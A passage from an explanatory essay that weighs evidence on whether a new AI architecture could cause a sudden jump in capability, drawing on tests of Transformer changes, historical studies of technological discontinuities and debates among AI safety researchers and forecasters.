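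With fixed values of a and b, every word fades from the state at the same rate, regardless of its importance. Early state-space models did worse than Transformers on text. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) let the update depend on the current word, so the network could learn what to keep. The update is still linear in h, so it still runs in parallel. Gu and Dao aimed to match the Transformer with computation that grows only in proportion to length. A text 100 times longer takes 100 times as much work, while attention would need 10,000 times as many comparisons. They reported gains on sequences of up to a million items.

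Mamba did not replace attention, but many developers have combined attention with Mamba or similar layers. Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21 Labs, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in 2025, has one attention layer for every three layers of a related recurrent type. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the layer structure of their best models, so the share of attention layers in those models is unknown.

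Attention probably survives in these hybrids for the same reason researchers introduced it in 2014. A few attention layers let the model look back at the exact wording, which a fixed-size state cannot hold. Mamba addressed a real problem, the amount of computation that long texts require, and its method reduces that computation in models that people use. The gain has been useful but well short of the Transformer's.

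### Testing the modifications side by side

Researchers have also proposed many smaller changes to the Transformer, usually with evidence that each one helps. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of them in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt each one in the same codebase and compared it with a Transformer of 223 million weights, keeping the training settings fixed and either the number of weights or the amount of calculation roughly constant. Each model trained on web text and was then tested on question answering, summarising and language understanding, with a separate run for translation. To measure random variation between runs, they repeated the first eighth of training five times for each design.

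Most of the changes made no meaningful difference or did harm. Those that helped were mostly small, such as a better activation function, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team used for the test. The biggest fall in loss, from 1.838 to 1.758, came from a mixture-of-experts network with five times as many weights but about the same amount of computation. Two designs that replaced attention with convolutions had final losses of 1.989 and 2.047.

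Narang and colleagues checked whether new designs did poorly because they needed their own settings. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the standard settings, and the best still did worse than the plain Transformer. The researchers also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

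The test predicted later practice fairly well. Two of the small changes that passed, the SwiGLU activation function and RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation step, are now standard in open models, and mixture-of-experts networks have become common.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 test with 19 mostly newer changes and models of 1.2 billion weights. By their count, only about five of the changes tested in 2021 had brought a meaningful gain. They judged models by their average score on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The unmodified model scored 48.3%, and repeated runs varied by about 0.2 points.

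Six changes scored above the noise at first sight. But with 19 comparisons and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%:

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62

After a correction for this, two changes remained, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. Models with the second change, which rearranges the normalisation steps, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. Five changes clearly made the model worse. One of these, replacing softmax in the attention formula, lowered performance by 16 points but raised loss by only 2.4% compared with the unmodified model, so measuring loss alone would not have revealed the damage.

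Zhao and colleagues also found larger gains at 3 billion weights, between 0.9 and 1.7 points, for all seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful at 1.2 billion. They ran the larger baseline only once, so an unusually poor baseline run could have made all seven look better than they were. The result is still a reason not to dismiss a change because of one small test. Two of the changes that failed came from teams that had reported gains on much larger models, one of them with 671 billion weights.

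### Undecided bids of 2026

Jerry Tworek founded Core Automation after leaving OpenAI in January 2026, where he had worked for seven years. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes the company's plans to develop new learning algorithms, architectures that scale better than Transformers, and a laboratory that automates its own research, but the announcement included no results.

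Other groups want to cut the cost of the long written reasoning that o1 introduced. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs Pathway, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that written reasoning is essentially glued on top of a Transformer. Pathway has built a model with 150 million weights that reasons in its internal numbers instead of words.

In a Transformer, the small network that follows attention in each layer stores much of what the model knows. A layer cannot use knowledge stored in later layers or go back to earlier ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) puts all the stored knowledge in one memory that every attention layer can consult. The model passes its internal state through a few layers several times and then writes several tokens at once.

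The laboratory's researchers trained a Mobius model and a Transformer from scratch, both with 7 billion weights, on the same amount of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mobius matched the Transformer's final score after 62.6% of the data, a 1.6-fold saving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a 1.6-fold saving equals about two and a half months of progress. The saving in compute may be smaller than the saving in data, because the researchers say that each pass through the shared memory is less efficient.

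The headline figure of nearly fourfold faster answers comes from a different experiment. The researchers converted Qwen3.5-35B, an existing Alibaba model, to the new design and trained it further. The converted model averaged 67.9 over nine general tests, against 65.1 for the original, though it scored lower on two of them. Most of the speedup came from shorter reasoning. On one algebra question, the converted model wrote 516 tokens and the original wrote 2,364. About half of the original's tokens repeated its derivation and checks.

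Further training can also shorten an ordinary Transformer's reasoning. The researchers compared their model with Qwen3.5 as Alibaba released it, not with a copy given the same extra training, so the architecture's share of the speed-up is unknown. They say they have not fully established why the reasoning became shorter. They have released the model's weights, so other groups can check its speed.

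### Early signs of a real jump

Three signs would have helped someone tell the successes from the failures beforehand, though these signs are easier to spot once the results are known.

The most useful evidence about a new design is how its gain changes as the test gets bigger or harder. The paper that introduced capsule networks showed them beating their rivals on digits but trailing them on small photographs. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, so a single small test would have understated it. Training the old and new designs at several sizes is much more informative than one small test, and it takes far less compute than one very large run.

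Independent replication is the sign closest to a yes-or-no test. Smeaton confirmed the results of Watt's engine early on, and several laboratories did the same for the turbo code. The best evidence for Itanium was a simulation by the company that designed it, and the first complete test chip came six years later, in 1999. Narang and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale, since several of the changes that passed their test had first been developed in the codebase they were using.

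Fit with existing hardware and software is a weaker sign, since it is a better guide to when a design will succeed than to whether it will. The Transformer suited graphics processors from the start. Itanium needed a new kind of compiler and new programs, while AMD's rival design needed neither. But Gallager's codes and backpropagation also fitted the machines of their day badly, and both succeeded decades later. A poor fit may also become harder to overcome. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could hold back rivals such as text diffusion models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage.

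The signs are mixed for Mobius. Its 1.6-fold data saving was measured at one model size on one test, and its shared memory puts more strain on the hardware than a Transformer does. Training both designs from scratch at three or four sizes, and then giving both the same further training, would show whether the saving grows with model size.

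## What the cases have in common, and how rare such jumps are

The table compares the six successful changes. It gives the dates of the idea, the first convincing version and wide use. The last column shows what an informed person could have predicted beforehand, whether that the change was possible, how large it would be or when it would come.

| Change | Binding constraint | Size of the gain | Dates | Earlier partial version | What people could predict |
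|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's condenser | Coal | 2 to 3.5 times the work from the same coal | 1765, 1776, about 1780 in Cornwall | Newcomen's engine, practical near coalfields | Possibility, rough size |
| Stored-program computer | Valves for memory, days of setup | About 50 times fewer valves per digit, setup in minutes | 1945, 1948, from 1950 | Turing's paper machine of 1936 | Possibility, rough size |
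| Turbo codes | Signal power | 31% less than NASA's standard code, half that of ordinary links | 1991, 1993, about 2003 | Gallager's codes, 1960 | Upper limit on size |
| Backpropagation | Compute for training hidden layers | About 20 million times less for a network of AlexNet's size | 1970, 1986, 2012 | Rosenblatt's rules of thumb, 1962 | None of the three |
| Transformer | Training compute and time | 3 to 7 times less than single networks in 2017, more at larger scale | 2014 (attention), 2017, 2022 | Attention added to recurrent networks | Possibility |
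| Reasoning training | Compute for better answers | Worth about 10 times the pre-training compute | 2022, 2024, 2025 | Prompts with worked steps | Possibility |

Nobody could have predicted when any of the six jumps would happen. People could estimate how large the improvement would be when physics or mathematics set a limit, as Shannon's theorem did for error-correcting codes and the wasted steam did for Watt's engine.

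Experts often disagreed about a method until someone made it work. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found this with penicillin, the laser and the atomic bomb. Some of the Manhattan Project's own scientists expected the bomb to fail entirely. Engineers also doubted Watt's engine, and coding theorists doubted the turbo code. The Transformer is an exception, since reviewers liked it at once.

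### What else had to be in place

Watt's engine needed Wilkinson's boring machine, and the 1945 computer design needed mercury memory. AlexNet needed graphics processors and a million labelled photographs. The Transformer and reasoning training could use hardware that developers already owned, which probably explains much of why they took less time to go from idea to wide use. Reasoning training took about three years, while backpropagation took 42. Gallager's codes don't fit this explanation, because chips became good enough to decode them long before anyone tried again.

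*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the risks of highly capable AI, uses this kind of dependence to argue that large jumps should be rare. If a goal requires solving several problems, solving one leaves the others as the bottleneck. On the converted ENIAC, for example, a far faster adder would have barely sped up a job that spent most of its time reading cards.

If the parts can replace one another instead, total progress is a sum of many contributions. For n equal and independent contributions, the relative variation of the sum is 1/√n that of each contribution. With 16 contributions, it is a quarter, so a leap in one is easy to miss in the total. According to the paper, researchers also take the easy gains first, which makes a single decisive insight harder to find later.

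This argument works well for improvements to parts chosen at random, but less well for the six changes in the table, because each relaxed the constraint that was holding back the whole system. Even then, the benefit lasts only until another constraint limits the system. Watt's pumping engine, for example, still could not drive a factory smoothly.

### Forgotten ideas and poor first versions

At least half a dozen people found backpropagation independently. MacKay and Spielman rediscovered Gallager's codes after about three decades of neglect. So an idea's date is a poor guide to when it will matter, and a promising idea may already be in an old thesis.

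Korzekwa found that famous advances usually follow lesser-known ones, and that counting these earlier advances often makes the calculated jump smaller. Arc lamps and explosively driven flashes had raised the record for light intensity before the laser did. Similarly, attention preceded the Transformer, and prompts with worked steps preceded o1.

Korzekwa also found that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing. The Manchester Baby fits this pattern, but the turbo code does not, since its first published version was already close to Shannon's limit. Korzekwa calls the four patterns impressions and gives about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

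### Gains that start small

Backpropagation is the clearest example of a gain that grows with scale. Since it costs about as much as three runs of the network, its saving over changing the weights one at a time is:

saving ≈ (number of weights + 1) ÷ 3

The method saves nothing on the two-weight network worked through earlier, but it saves a factor of about 334 on a network with a thousand weights and 20 million on AlexNet, which has 60 million. Someone who tested it only on the smallest possible network would have seen no reason to use it.

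The Transformer's gain over the LSTM also grows, though much more slowly. Watt's saving did not grow this way, and Shannon's limit capped the turbo code's gain.

Researchers can sometimes find signs that a gain depends on scale without paying for a huge training run. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classified algorithms as compute-dependent or compute-independent, partly by checking which appeared only in the largest published models. This evidence is indirect, because large developers may adopt a method for other reasons, and it can't be used for methods that nobody has yet tried at scale.

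### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

These six changes are famous successes, so they can't show how often such changes happen. The best-known attempt to find out is AI Impacts' study of 38 trends in 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Researchers judged that 14 of them were both larger than a century and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events caused those 14, since one event can break several records. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

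| Event | Record it broke | Years ahead | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a colossal scale |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Time to send a short message | 2,085 | A land technology taken under the sea |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | A ship about five times as heavy as any before |
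| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Time to send a short message | 1,335 | A cable that lasted |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A gun designed for range at the cost of accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft with enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | A much thinner structure without the usual trusses |
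| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | Nuclear fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets with enough range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new kind of material |

Of these, only the bridge looks much like an architectural change. Its designers relied on a new theory of how suspension bridges behave, which let them leave out the stiffening that earlier long bridges had. The others came mostly from new physics, new materials, a new kind of vehicle or a willingness to build something enormous. One event in 38 trends is far too little evidence to estimate how often architectural jumps occur.

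Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't compete until they had a range of about 1,600 miles, and by the time one did, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Similarly, a gain that depends on scale can stay hidden until developers have enough compute to benefit from it.

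AI Impacts expressed the frequency of large, clear jumps in several ways:

- 32% of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one.
- 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, or about one in 70.
- An average trend had 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.
- 14% of all progress came from them, so gradual improvement and smaller or less clear jumps supplied the other 86%.

The 32% is the chance of finding a large jump somewhere in a long history, while the one in 70 is the chance that the next record will be a large jump. A forecaster looking at the next few years should not use the 32%.

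### Where the jumps came

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measured. A "feature" is a desirable quality that is not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is close to the main purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Trends with a jump of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
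| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Most of the jumps were therefore in qualities that few people were trying hard to improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the AI Impacts study as a search for rapid progress on metrics that people were optimising for, but many of these metrics don't fit that description. Shipowners, for example, wanted profitable ships, and the *Great Eastern* lost money for years.

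The coal, signal power and compute in the six architectural cases are much closer to performance measures. None of the six performance trends in the study had a jump of a century, but six is a very small sample. Even if 39% of all performance trends had such a jump, a sample of six would contain none about one time in twenty.

Jumps also tended to come with changes in the speed of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump may signal more fast progress to come, but says someone should check this before relying on it.

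Part of the link comes from how AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a record rises by one unit a year for decades and then by ten units a year, with a new record every five years. The first record after the change is 50 units higher, an increase that would have taken 50 years at the old rate. Because it took only five, AI Impacts' formula counts it as a 45-year jump, although only the slope has changed. The rules start a new trend only at the third point of a faster period, so a steeper slope will often count as a jump first.

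The link between a jump and faster progress afterwards probably isn't entirely artificial, because new technologies leave easy improvements to make. Korzekwa notes that telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it. But computer hardware improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology. Turbo codes are another counterexample, because they left almost nothing to gain.

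### Why the rates are probably too high

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its figures are at best a loose upper bound on how often they occur. Its earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, described the base rate as extremely low. Grace's update concluded that large jumps were more common than that, though still not very common. The estimate rose partly because a more systematic method found many jumps that nobody would have noticed on a graph.

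A few features of the study could have led it to undercount jumps. Researchers followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period. They left out cases for which they could find no data, and they didn't count a metric's first rise from zero. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists about fifty further suggestions that nobody had fully investigated, including the fast Fourier transform, a much quicker way of splitting a signal into frequencies, and the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best plan under a set of limits. Both resemble the AI cases more closely than a pyramid does. These omissions make the bound less secure, but selection on this scale probably has a larger effect.

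The size of a jump depends at least as much on the metric as on the technology. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable was a jump of two thousand years for short messages but no progress for long ones. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead in energy per weight, but were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead among those still standing.

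The choice of trend line has a similar effect. Land speed had no jump of ten years when measured against one straight line through all the records, but it had four when measured against several shorter lines. All ten trends that seemed to change between linear and exponential had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 that kept a steady shape. Some of those jumps may reflect a poor fit more than a change in the technology.

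### Sempere's fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the jumps were big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and the transistor.

Sempere then assumed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four technologies out of 50. The estimated chance of a big jump is therefore between 8% and 24%, depending on how strict the test is. For the eleven big jumps other than printing, the average wait was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. That comes to about 1% a year, but only for technologies that did have a jump.

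The steam engine appears on the list as a "maybe" of medium size, with credit to both Newcomen and Watt. Apart from perpetual motion machines, nearly everything on the list worked, so the sample is still biased towards successes.

One reader objected that "continuous" has almost no meaning here, because anyone with enough records can draw a smooth line through anything. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the governments and other large groups that had to respond to it. Sempere replied that a tendency to draw such smooth lines would make the figure of 12 out of 50 an underestimate.

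Another reader pointed out that broad fields such as robotics contain many technologies and so have more chances of a jump. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow fields. There were only about ten or a dozen big jumps in total, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference. A field's breadth also matters whenever the figure is used, because a jump in one part of a field may leave the rest unchanged.

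Other readers disagreed about how many of the twelve were jumps in technique. Wartime governments spent heavily on radar, for example, so its progress may simply reflect the spending. One reader calculated that an AI project costing $1 trillion, when the largest so far had cost about $100 million, would put spending slightly under four years ahead of its trend. The 8% figure also rests on a guess that one big jump in three is clear enough to count. Sempere's main improvement on AI Impacts is a less biased list, but his judgements about each entry are much rougher.

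### Evidence from algorithms

Software is a better sample to compare with AI methods. Sherry and Thompson (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, reviewed 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. They grouped algorithms into families, each made up of the known methods for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use the algorithms in new ways.

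MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* covers 113 algorithm families, which average eight algorithms each, only a couple of them more efficient than earlier ones. The full paper, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), reports an average of 1.44 improvements per family. It also reports that 34% of existing families improved in the 1970s and that this share fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical best.

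Sherry and Thompson measured how the work grows with the size of the problem, so many of these gains depend on scale. The fast Fourier transform replaced a method that takes about n² steps with one that takes about n × log₂ n:

| Number of data points, n | Old method (steps) | Fast Fourier transform (steps) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |

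The 14% is the share of problems that had a transformative improvement at some point, not the share of proposed methods that succeed. In the 2021 and 2026 tests of Transformer modifications, roughly one change in ten brought a meaningful gain, and most of the gains were small.

Progress can also look smooth when measured by results on real problems. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found mostly incremental improvement that formed a fairly smooth curve over years. A mathematical breakthrough may spread into practice slowly, and small engineering gains fill the time between breakthroughs.

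Small steps are common in many fields. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Sood and Tellis, who followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that they improved in steps, with little progress in between. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied records of scientific discovery and 2,067 contests on Kaggle, where people compete to make the best predictions from data. They attribute the pattern to occasional radical changes of approach, each followed by many refinements. But AI Impacts' formula subtracts the years between records, so a staircase-shaped graph is not evidence of large jumps.

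### How the six cases score

None of the six changes clearly passes AI Impacts' test.

| Change | Years ahead of the earlier trend | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's condenser | From 7 to about 230 | Depends on the trend line |
| Stored-program computer | No trend to compare with | Left out |
| Turbo codes | About 12 years late | No jump |
| Backpropagation, judged by AlexNet | 3 to 6 | Below the threshold |
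| Transformer | 2 to 4.5 | Below the threshold |
| Reasoning training | Less than 1 | Below the threshold |

The size of Watt's jump depends almost entirely on where the trend begins. If it begins with the best engine of 1769, his engine was seven or eight years early. If the engines of 1720 were already as good as that one, since the design had barely changed, the best duty rose from 7.44 million to 9.45 million in 52 years, or 0.039 million a year. At that rate, the rise to 18.5 million by 1778 would have taken about 234 years. It took six, so Watt's engine was 228 years early. With exponential growth, which AI Impacts prefers in doubtful cases, it was 140 years early. A record with so few reliable points would probably not count as a clear trend, so the jump might be large enough to qualify but lack a clear trend to measure it against.

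The Transformer's figure is probably too low because the trend includes the Transformer's own effect. All three AI figures also look small partly because the field was already moving fast.

The Haber process, which fixes nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser, shows that an ordinary-sized gain can change a great deal. According to AI Impacts, it needed about 60% less energy than a method developed eight years earlier, which had itself needed at most half the energy of one from two years before that. On those figures the Haber process was not ahead of its trend, though AI Impacts has reopened the case because of a problem with the data. The process seems to have been the improvement that made fixing nitrogen affordable, and it now supplies much of the nitrogen in human bodies. The change was slow, since production of a rival nitrogen fertiliser did not peak until 1945, about thirty years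 after the Haber process reached industrial scale.

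## Is another architectural jump in AI likely?

Large, clear jumps are rare in the historical records, and none of the six architectural changes was clearly one. Some researchers expect AI to be an exception. They think current systems are one or a few ideas short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can.

A new design could also replace the Transformer without causing a jump. If the Transformer stopped improving and developers switched to a better design, the overall trend might hardly change. Another design as important as the Transformer has perhaps an even chance of appearing within ten years. A gain that puts AI ten years ahead of its trend is much less likely.

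### Chimpanzees and reactors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, bases much of his case on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and differ by fairly few genetic changes, but only humans build nuclear power stations. In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees had at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their impact. He concluded that a small change to the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

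He also compared AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before:

neutrons after n generations = starting number × kⁿ

A nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depending on k, the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. If k is 0.999, only about 0.005% of the neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold when AI systems become able to improve themselves.

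Arguments of this kind have two nicknames, "secret sauce" and "missing gear". *Secret sauce for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, describes the first as the view that a small number of insights lead to AGI and that the last one will be a big breakthrough. *Missing gear for intelligence*, on the same wiki, describes a part that can be small, but the machine does not work properly without it.

AI Impacts answered both arguments in 2018. It accepted that intelligence might be simple, since evolution found it fairly quickly, but noted that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. The architectural cases support this reply. Watt's separate condenser and Berrou's pair of decoders were very simple ideas, and neither clearly passed the test for a large jump.

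Its reply to the missing gear is that developers would spend heavily to get it, which would prevent a sudden jump in value for money. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive. This argument holds only if the manufacturers know where the threshold is. AI developers don't know which missing part, if any, would make the difference, so they can't spend in proportion to its value.

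AI Impacts also doubted that the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies a similar jump in AI. Evolution did not select animals for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers aim for useful abilities and may therefore find weaker versions first. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge. Yudkowsky objected that replies like these show only that AI could develop more smoothly than human intelligence did, not that it will.

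### What a crowded field leaves undiscovered

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, took the opposite view. He expects large, well-funded projects to have already picked the "low hanging fruit". In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, he gave two reasons: valuable technology usually takes a lot of work, and more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. The Wright brothers had little competition because an early aeroplane was worth little, and it took years of further work to make aeroplanes important.

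Yudkowsky replied that advances often come where few people are looking. Many companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but no other medium-sized team with that much computing power was trying to do the same. Christiano answered that this lack of competition explained the jump. Individual programmers had written the earlier Go programs, so a large laboratory's arrival brought a few years of progress at once, which can't easily happen in an industry that already spends heavily.

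The history of error-correcting codes suggests a limit to Christiano's argument. Specialists neglected Gallager's codes for 30 years because they thought the codes were impractical. Researchers in a crowded field search the popular directions thoroughly, but they can still neglect an idea that most of them have dismissed. AI researchers now concentrate heavily on Transformers, so this could happen again.

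The two men also disagreed about the Transformer. Yudkowsky asked whether it would show up as a jump on graphs of AI progress. Christiano said "not really", though he had only one good graph in mind, and added that the Transformer had appeared before people were testing the tasks on which it helps most. Later experiments partly support both men, because the Transformer's saving was large but equal to only a few years of progress.

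Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a starting estimate of about 5% for a sudden leap, assuming that roughly one technology in twenty has had such an effect, and saw nothing about AI that should change the figure much. Rob Bensinger objected that general intelligence had already let humans take over the world. He compared relying on the one-in-twenty figure to standing in a bookshop and doubting that it sells books because most shops don't.

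Shah agreed that he would change his estimate for something as new as nuclear physics was in 1945, but he did not see why a brain should be a different kind of thing from a neural network. Progress since 2023 is some evidence for Shah's view, because models built on the Transformer have gone from doing tasks that take people a few minutes to doing tasks that take people about a week. This progress does not rule out a better method that nobody has found.

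The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he proposed a test of whether AI is different. A study in *Science* had found that citation counts follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. If AI progress came in unusually large lumps, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations.

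Hanson predicted that they would not, but he presented no citation data for AI. He also noted that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, not the size of its advance, which would weaken the test because every field would then produce the same curve. He thought this unlikely. One reader raised the atomic bomb, whose many small improvements added nothing to its explosive power until together they yielded 22 kilotons.

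### A more efficient way to learn

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that language models will never reach AGI and that a very different kind of AI will. He conceded that valuable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, but wheeled suitcases were an exception. His main evidence was the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. This one design lets people learn languages, run companies and do physics. Nobody knows how it works, so he concluded that at least one powerful way of learning is still undiscovered.

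Byrnes guessed that a system of this kind could learn to think at a human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. He also expected only 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive results and AI far beyond human ability. These estimates come from his view of what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that could test them.

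Ryan Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Researchers would combine it with language models, and progress would speed up without a sudden jump. The early versions would be inefficient, so a developer with a huge cluster would have a system that automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a graphics card. He added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers took years to get from that core to current systems.

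They also disagreed about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes argued that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and that going far beyond it took very little more. Greenblatt estimated that this second step would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. At a tenfold gain per year, that equals one and a half to two and a half years of AI software progress.

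Another participant in the discussion argued that evolution improves brains one step at a time, so each part of the design must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who copied the parts one by one should therefore see gradual gains. A critic answered that researchers might copy the parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

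The history of AI designs supports Greenblatt's view on this point. Attention first appeared as an addition to recurrent networks, and developers now mix Mamba layers with attention layers. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence against that expectation, because it found that AI was probably the main reason for the company's faster progress.

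Byrnes returned to the dispute in February 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimated the gains from improving the core learning algorithm since 2018, leaving out the Transformer itself and the correction of its training recipe:

3 (mixture of experts) × 1.5 (five smaller changes) × 2 (other changes) = 9

He rounded this up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He thinks researchers get close to the best a method can do quite quickly, so a new method would also reach its full strength quickly, without the long refinement that Greenblatt expects. Byrnes called the comparison weak evidence. Language models also improved for years through more data and compute, and his argument requires a method that depends on neither.

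### Waiting for the next Transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responded to people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new idea. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Nine years had passed since the Transformer, so the median estimate for the next advance of that size was nine more years.

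His figures fit a simple formula. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between the Transformer and its successor. The remaining wait is longer than t years only if the nine years so far make up less than 9 ÷ (9 + t) of the whole gap, and the probability of that is the same fraction:

chance of waiting longer than t years = 9 ÷ (9 + t)

The chance of waiting more than three years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. There is also a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

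The result depends heavily on the event that starts the clock. The table applies the formula to other events, most of them from Alexander's own list of landmarks:

| Last advance of the chosen size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human preferences, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 43% | 71% |
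| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16% | 38% |
| Popular use of backpropagation, 1986 | 40 | 13 years | 7% | 20% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 5% | 14% |

Bigger advances should take longer to arrive, so the differences between the estimates are partly reasonable. But people disagree about which advances to group together. Reasoning training may have raised scores on some tests as much as the Transformer did, and counting the two as equally important raises the estimated chance of another such advance within three years from 25% to 60%.

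The formula also uses only one past event. Deep learning and the Transformer are two advances of similar scale in the 40 years since 1986, an average of one every 20 years. If such advances arrive at a steady rate, the chance of one in any three-year period is 14%. A sensible range for the chance of an advance on the Transformer's scale within three years is therefore 14% to 25%.

Growth in the number of researchers could shorten the wait. Suppose research effort has doubled every three years since 2017, continues to do so, and matters more than elapsed time. Applying the same reasoning to accumulated effort instead of years then gives a 25% chance within about 13 months. But the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out, so advances in a growing field arrive at a fairly constant rate. Since AI research has grown unusually fast,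 he treats the Lindy figures as an upper limit on the wait.

Alexander does not expect a new design to break the trend. He thinks laboratories will stay with language models as long as extra compute keeps improving them. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the ideas they already have, and then for progress to resume from the same level at about the same speed.

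### The trend a jump has to beat

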